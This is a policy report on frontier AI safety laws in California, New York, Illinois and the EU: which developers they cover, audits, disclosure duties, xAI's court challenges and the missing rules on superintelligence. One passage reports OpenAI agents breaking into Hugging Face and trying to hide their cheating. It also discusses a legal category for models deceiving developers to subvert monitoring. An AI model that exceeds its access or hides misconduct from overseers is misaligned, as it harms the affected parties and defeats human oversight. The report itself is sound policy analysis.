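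Illinois is the only one of the three states to require audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor sees unredacted documents, may have no financial interest in the company, and can't be paid based on the result. The company then has 30 days to publish the auditor's report, with redactions. The audit checks whether the company does what its framework promises, so a company with weak promises could pass easily. But the auditor must also assess whether the senior staff responsible have real authority, which outsiders can rarely learn.

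The EU's AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Providers of the most advanced models must also test them, reduce severe risks and report serious incidents. A voluntary Code of Practice, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, gives companies a simple way to show that they comply. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists 21 companies that signed the whole Code, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. SSI, DeepSeek and Alibaba aren't on the list.

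Meta refused to sign, arguing that signing would hold back new products and that Europe had taken the "wrong path on AI" (Euronews, 2025). It must still obey the AI Act, but without the legal certainty for signatories described in Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025).

Signing the Code doesn't guarantee openness either. Signatories with the most advanced models send their safety framework to the EU's AI Office, but they need to publish only a summary, and only where that helps to assess or reduce risk. Mistral could therefore comply with the Code without publishing its framework. Any company unsure what to write can start from METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), which draws mainly on the Code's safety chapter and has sections on monitoring after release, outside assessors and responsibility for risk within the company.

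### Which companies the laws reach

| Company | SB 53 | RAISE Act | SB 315 | EU AI Act | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered | Revenue far above $500 million; sells models in the US and Europe |
| xAI | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered | Revenue includes affiliates such as SpaceX; sells models in both markets |
| SSI | No framework required; lighter duties unclear | Same | Same | Not covered | No product revenue and no released model |
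| DeepSeek | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Covered; strictest duties unclear | Foreign developer; computing power and revenue uncertain |
| Alibaba | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Covered; strictest duties unclear | Foreign developer; ample revenue, but computing power uncertain |

The state laws don't require SSI to publish a safety approach because that requirement applies only to developers with enough revenue. SSI has raised billions of dollars but sells nothing. NVIDIA's revenue would count only if NVIDIA controlled SSI, and the two companies announced an investment, not a takeover. If SSI has started training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, it is already a frontier developer under California law, which prohibits it from misleading people about catastrophic risk or retaliating against safety staff who report a serious danger. SSI hasn't disclosed whether it has started such training.

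Suppose SSI released a superintelligence in California in March 2027 and earned $2 billion from it that year. At release, SSI would have to publish its web address, a way to contact it, the release date, the model's languages and types of output, its intended uses, and any restrictions on them. It wouldn't have to publish a risk assessment. Its duty to publish a framework would begin in January 2028, because the law's revenue threshold is based on the previous calendar year. The EU has no revenue threshold, so its strictest duties would apply as soon as SSI released the model there.

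California could fix this fairly easily. By January 2027 its Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the definitions. The aim is for "large frontier developer" to cover "well-resourced" companies, and SSI is plainly one. The department could recommend counting capital raised, or spending on computing power, alongside revenue.

For DeepSeek, the first obstacle is the computing threshold. Training a language model takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, or fragment of text, that the model reads. DeepSeek-V3, which shares its base with R1, uses 37 billion of its parameters at a time, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. That gives

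6 × (3.7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.48 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations,

about a thirtieth of the states' threshold and a third of the EU's. V4 Pro came out more than a year later and may have used far more. But a threshold based on computing power will tend to miss developers that have learned to manage with fewer chips, as Chinese companies have had to. DeepSeek's revenue is uncertain too, and the total would probably include that of High-Flyer, the hedge fund Liang also controls.

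Releasing a model's weights openly does not exempt a company from the state laws. California defines deploying a model as making it available to others for "use, modification, copying, or combination with other software", which closely fits an open-weight release. The EU reduces some paperwork for open models, but not for the most advanced ones.

Being foreign doesn't exempt a company either. The law firm Crowell & Moring argues in *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* that the laws cover any developer whose models are accessible to users in the three states, which would include every major frontier developer. Penalties would be harder to collect from some foreign companies than from others. Alibaba has shares listed in New York and a cloud business in the United States, so a state would have something to pursue, but DeepSeek could probably ignore a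 judgment.

### What the laws have produced so far

As legal deadlines approached, five companies, including Meta and xAI, published fuller safety frameworks. The AI Safety Index noted this progress but also found weak thresholds and few independent audits.

SB 53 may encourage weak thresholds. A large developer can face a penalty for breaking its own framework, but the law sets no minimum for how strict that framework must be. A company therefore takes much more legal risk by promising to withhold any model that scores above 5% on some test than by promising to keep risks "acceptable". xAI removed its numerical limits five months after the law took effect, though European rules may have prompted that change instead.

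The duty to justify changes is more promising. If the June 2026 rewrite was among the xAI revisions that Zhu found unexplained, California's attorney general could reasonably ask xAI for its justification.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report published a year after SB 53 passed, defends the law as a way of gathering evidence. Governments risk entrenching bad rules if they act too early and leaving people exposed if they wait. SB 53 lets companies design their own safety practices and has them disclose the evidence, so that officials can verify it and write better rules later. On this view, weak frameworks are tolerable at first because they at least show lawmakers what to fix. But the approach only works if somebody verifies the evidence, and the report concludes that California still needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation. Its open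 questions include which companies the policy should cover and how detailed frameworks should be.

Singer, Ziosi and colleagues have close ties to both the government and the companies the law covers. One member of the writing group now works at the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the companies' reports. Another has joined Anthropic, and one of the report's advisers has joined OpenAI.

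The report also recommends that California make sure it hears enough about serious incidents. For example, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, nobody was killed or injured and the damage was far below $1 billion, so the breach doesn't fit most of SB 53's categories of critical incident. The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behavior, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. The agents' attempt to hide their cheating might qualify, but OpenAI could easily argue otherwise. Lawmakers deliberately limited some categories to incidents that actually cause harm, according to the California State Assembly analysis.

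### The dispute over Grok 4.5

xAI launched Grok 4.5 on 8 July 2026, according to CNA's *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5 model for coding, agentic tasks*. The Midas Project, the watchdog that had checked the Seoul commitments, accused the company of releasing it without the report that SB 53 requires. The news site Forkast similarly reported that the model came with no model card, system card or safety benchmarks. Neither xAI nor California's attorney general appears to have answered the accusation in public.

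xAI published a model card for Grok 4.5 under its new name, SpaceXAI. The card's stated primary purpose is to detail the model's capabilities. A model card can satisfy SB 53, but a large developer must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments by the time it releases the model. The accusation therefore depends on whether xAI published the card by 8 July and whether it included those summaries there or in another document. xAI fell short if it failed to do either.

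xAI knew how to write such a report. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), published three months earlier, covers malicious use and loss of control, and describes tests on weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation under the company's framework. Forkast's *Grok 4.6 Matches GPT-5.6 Sol on Composite Intelligence* (2026) calls the August model the second release in a row without a card, which is hard to square with the existing Grok 4.5 card unless that card came late or Forkast missed it. The coding company Cursor describes the official card for the next model, Grok 4.7, as including safeguard evaluations.

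Even if California sued and won, xAI would pay at most $1 million for each violation. That would do little to make xAI delay a launch, given that SpaceX agreed in June to buy Cursor's maker for $60 billion. A ruling that xAI broke a safety law might matter more than the fine, because customers and investors would hear about it.

### xAI's lawsuit over training data

xAI is also fighting a disclosure law in court. California's AB 2013 has required developers since January 2026 to post a high-level summary of the data they used to train their generative AI, including 12 categories of information. xAI sued on 29 December 2025 to have the law declared unconstitutional and permanently blocked, as the law firm Goodwin (2026) explains. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, calls the law "modest on its face" but thinks the case deserves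 attention for the constitutional arguments it previews.

The company argues that the law compels it to speak, in violation of the First Amendment, and that it does this because of the company's viewpoint. It also claims that disclosure would destroy its trade secrets, so the state would be taking property without compensation. Finally, it calls the law unconstitutionally vague.

A federal court refused to suspend the law while the case continues, and xAI appealed. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* describes the case as pending before the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. Much depends on how demanding a test the judges apply:

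| Test | What California would have to show | Who favors it |
|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | A compelling interest, and a law narrowly tailored to it | xAI |
| Intermediate scrutiny | A substantial interest, and a law that directly advances it | The lower court applied it |
| Rational basis | A reasonable link to a legitimate interest | California, and nearly 30 groups and individuals supporting it |

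A broad win for xAI on free speech grounds could endanger SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315, because all three compel companies to publish. Transformer reports that a win on property or vagueness grounds would probably threaten other laws less. That seems right for property, since all three laws let companies redact trade secrets from the documents they publish. Ben Rashkovich, a lawyer at a group supporting California, expects the courts to lean toward the state.

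Even under strict scrutiny, the safety laws would be more likely to survive than AB 2013. California defends AB 2013 as helping consumers decide what to buy, but it could defend SB 53 as helping to prevent mass deaths, a far more compelling interest. However, judges might ask why the public needs the documents when a regulator could read them in confidence, as in the EU. If states had to switch to confidential reports, officials would still learn about the risks, but outsiders would have to guess at them again.

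xAI's trade-secret argument looks weaker because the company seems to have published a training-data summary for Grok 4.5 under European rules. Kieran Maynard, who compares such summaries, added it to his collection. The European form sorts the amount of data into very broad bands, though, and California's 12 categories could force xAI to reveal more.

The company also objected to another kind of rule when it sued in April 2026 to stop Colorado from enforcing its AI Act, according to Simpson's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026).

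### What none of the laws requires

None of the three state laws mentions superintelligence. They require large developers to explain how they manage catastrophic risk from frontier models, which include models the developers have trained or started training but not systems they hope to build. The EU's Code of Practice goes a little further by requiring signatories to assess the risk of loss of control and to estimate when they will build a model in a higher risk tier than any of their existing ones, though such an estimate isn't a plan for controlling that model.

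| Part of a superintelligence strategy | Nearest legal duty | What a company may still leave out |
|---|---|---|
| How to align the system | Describe safeguards against catastrophic risk | Any method for systems beyond today's models |
| How to detect a system escaping control | Describe how it manages models that circumvent oversight internally | Test results, which may go to officials in confidence |
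| When to halt | Describe thresholds, and review risks before release or extensive internal use | Any commitment to stop training |
| Who decides | Describe internal governance; in Illinois, an auditor assesses senior staff's authority | Whether anyone can overrule the chief executive |
| Who governs the system afterwards | None | Everything |

The duties on internal use are the most relevant to superintelligence, since the danger may come before any release. But they apply only to large developers, so they don't cover SSI. SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract. If the US government hired a company to build a superintelligence in secret, the contract could override parts of California's law.

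Singer, Ziosi and colleagues list recursive self-improvement among the challenges that California has yet to address. New York may be able to act on it sooner, because the RAISE Act lets the state's new office consider further reporting and publication requirements by regulation. The office could require every large developer to state whether it has a plan for systems more capable than people, and who has the authority to halt their training. That requirement would apply to Meta and xAI, but not to SSI unless New York also changed its revenue threshold.
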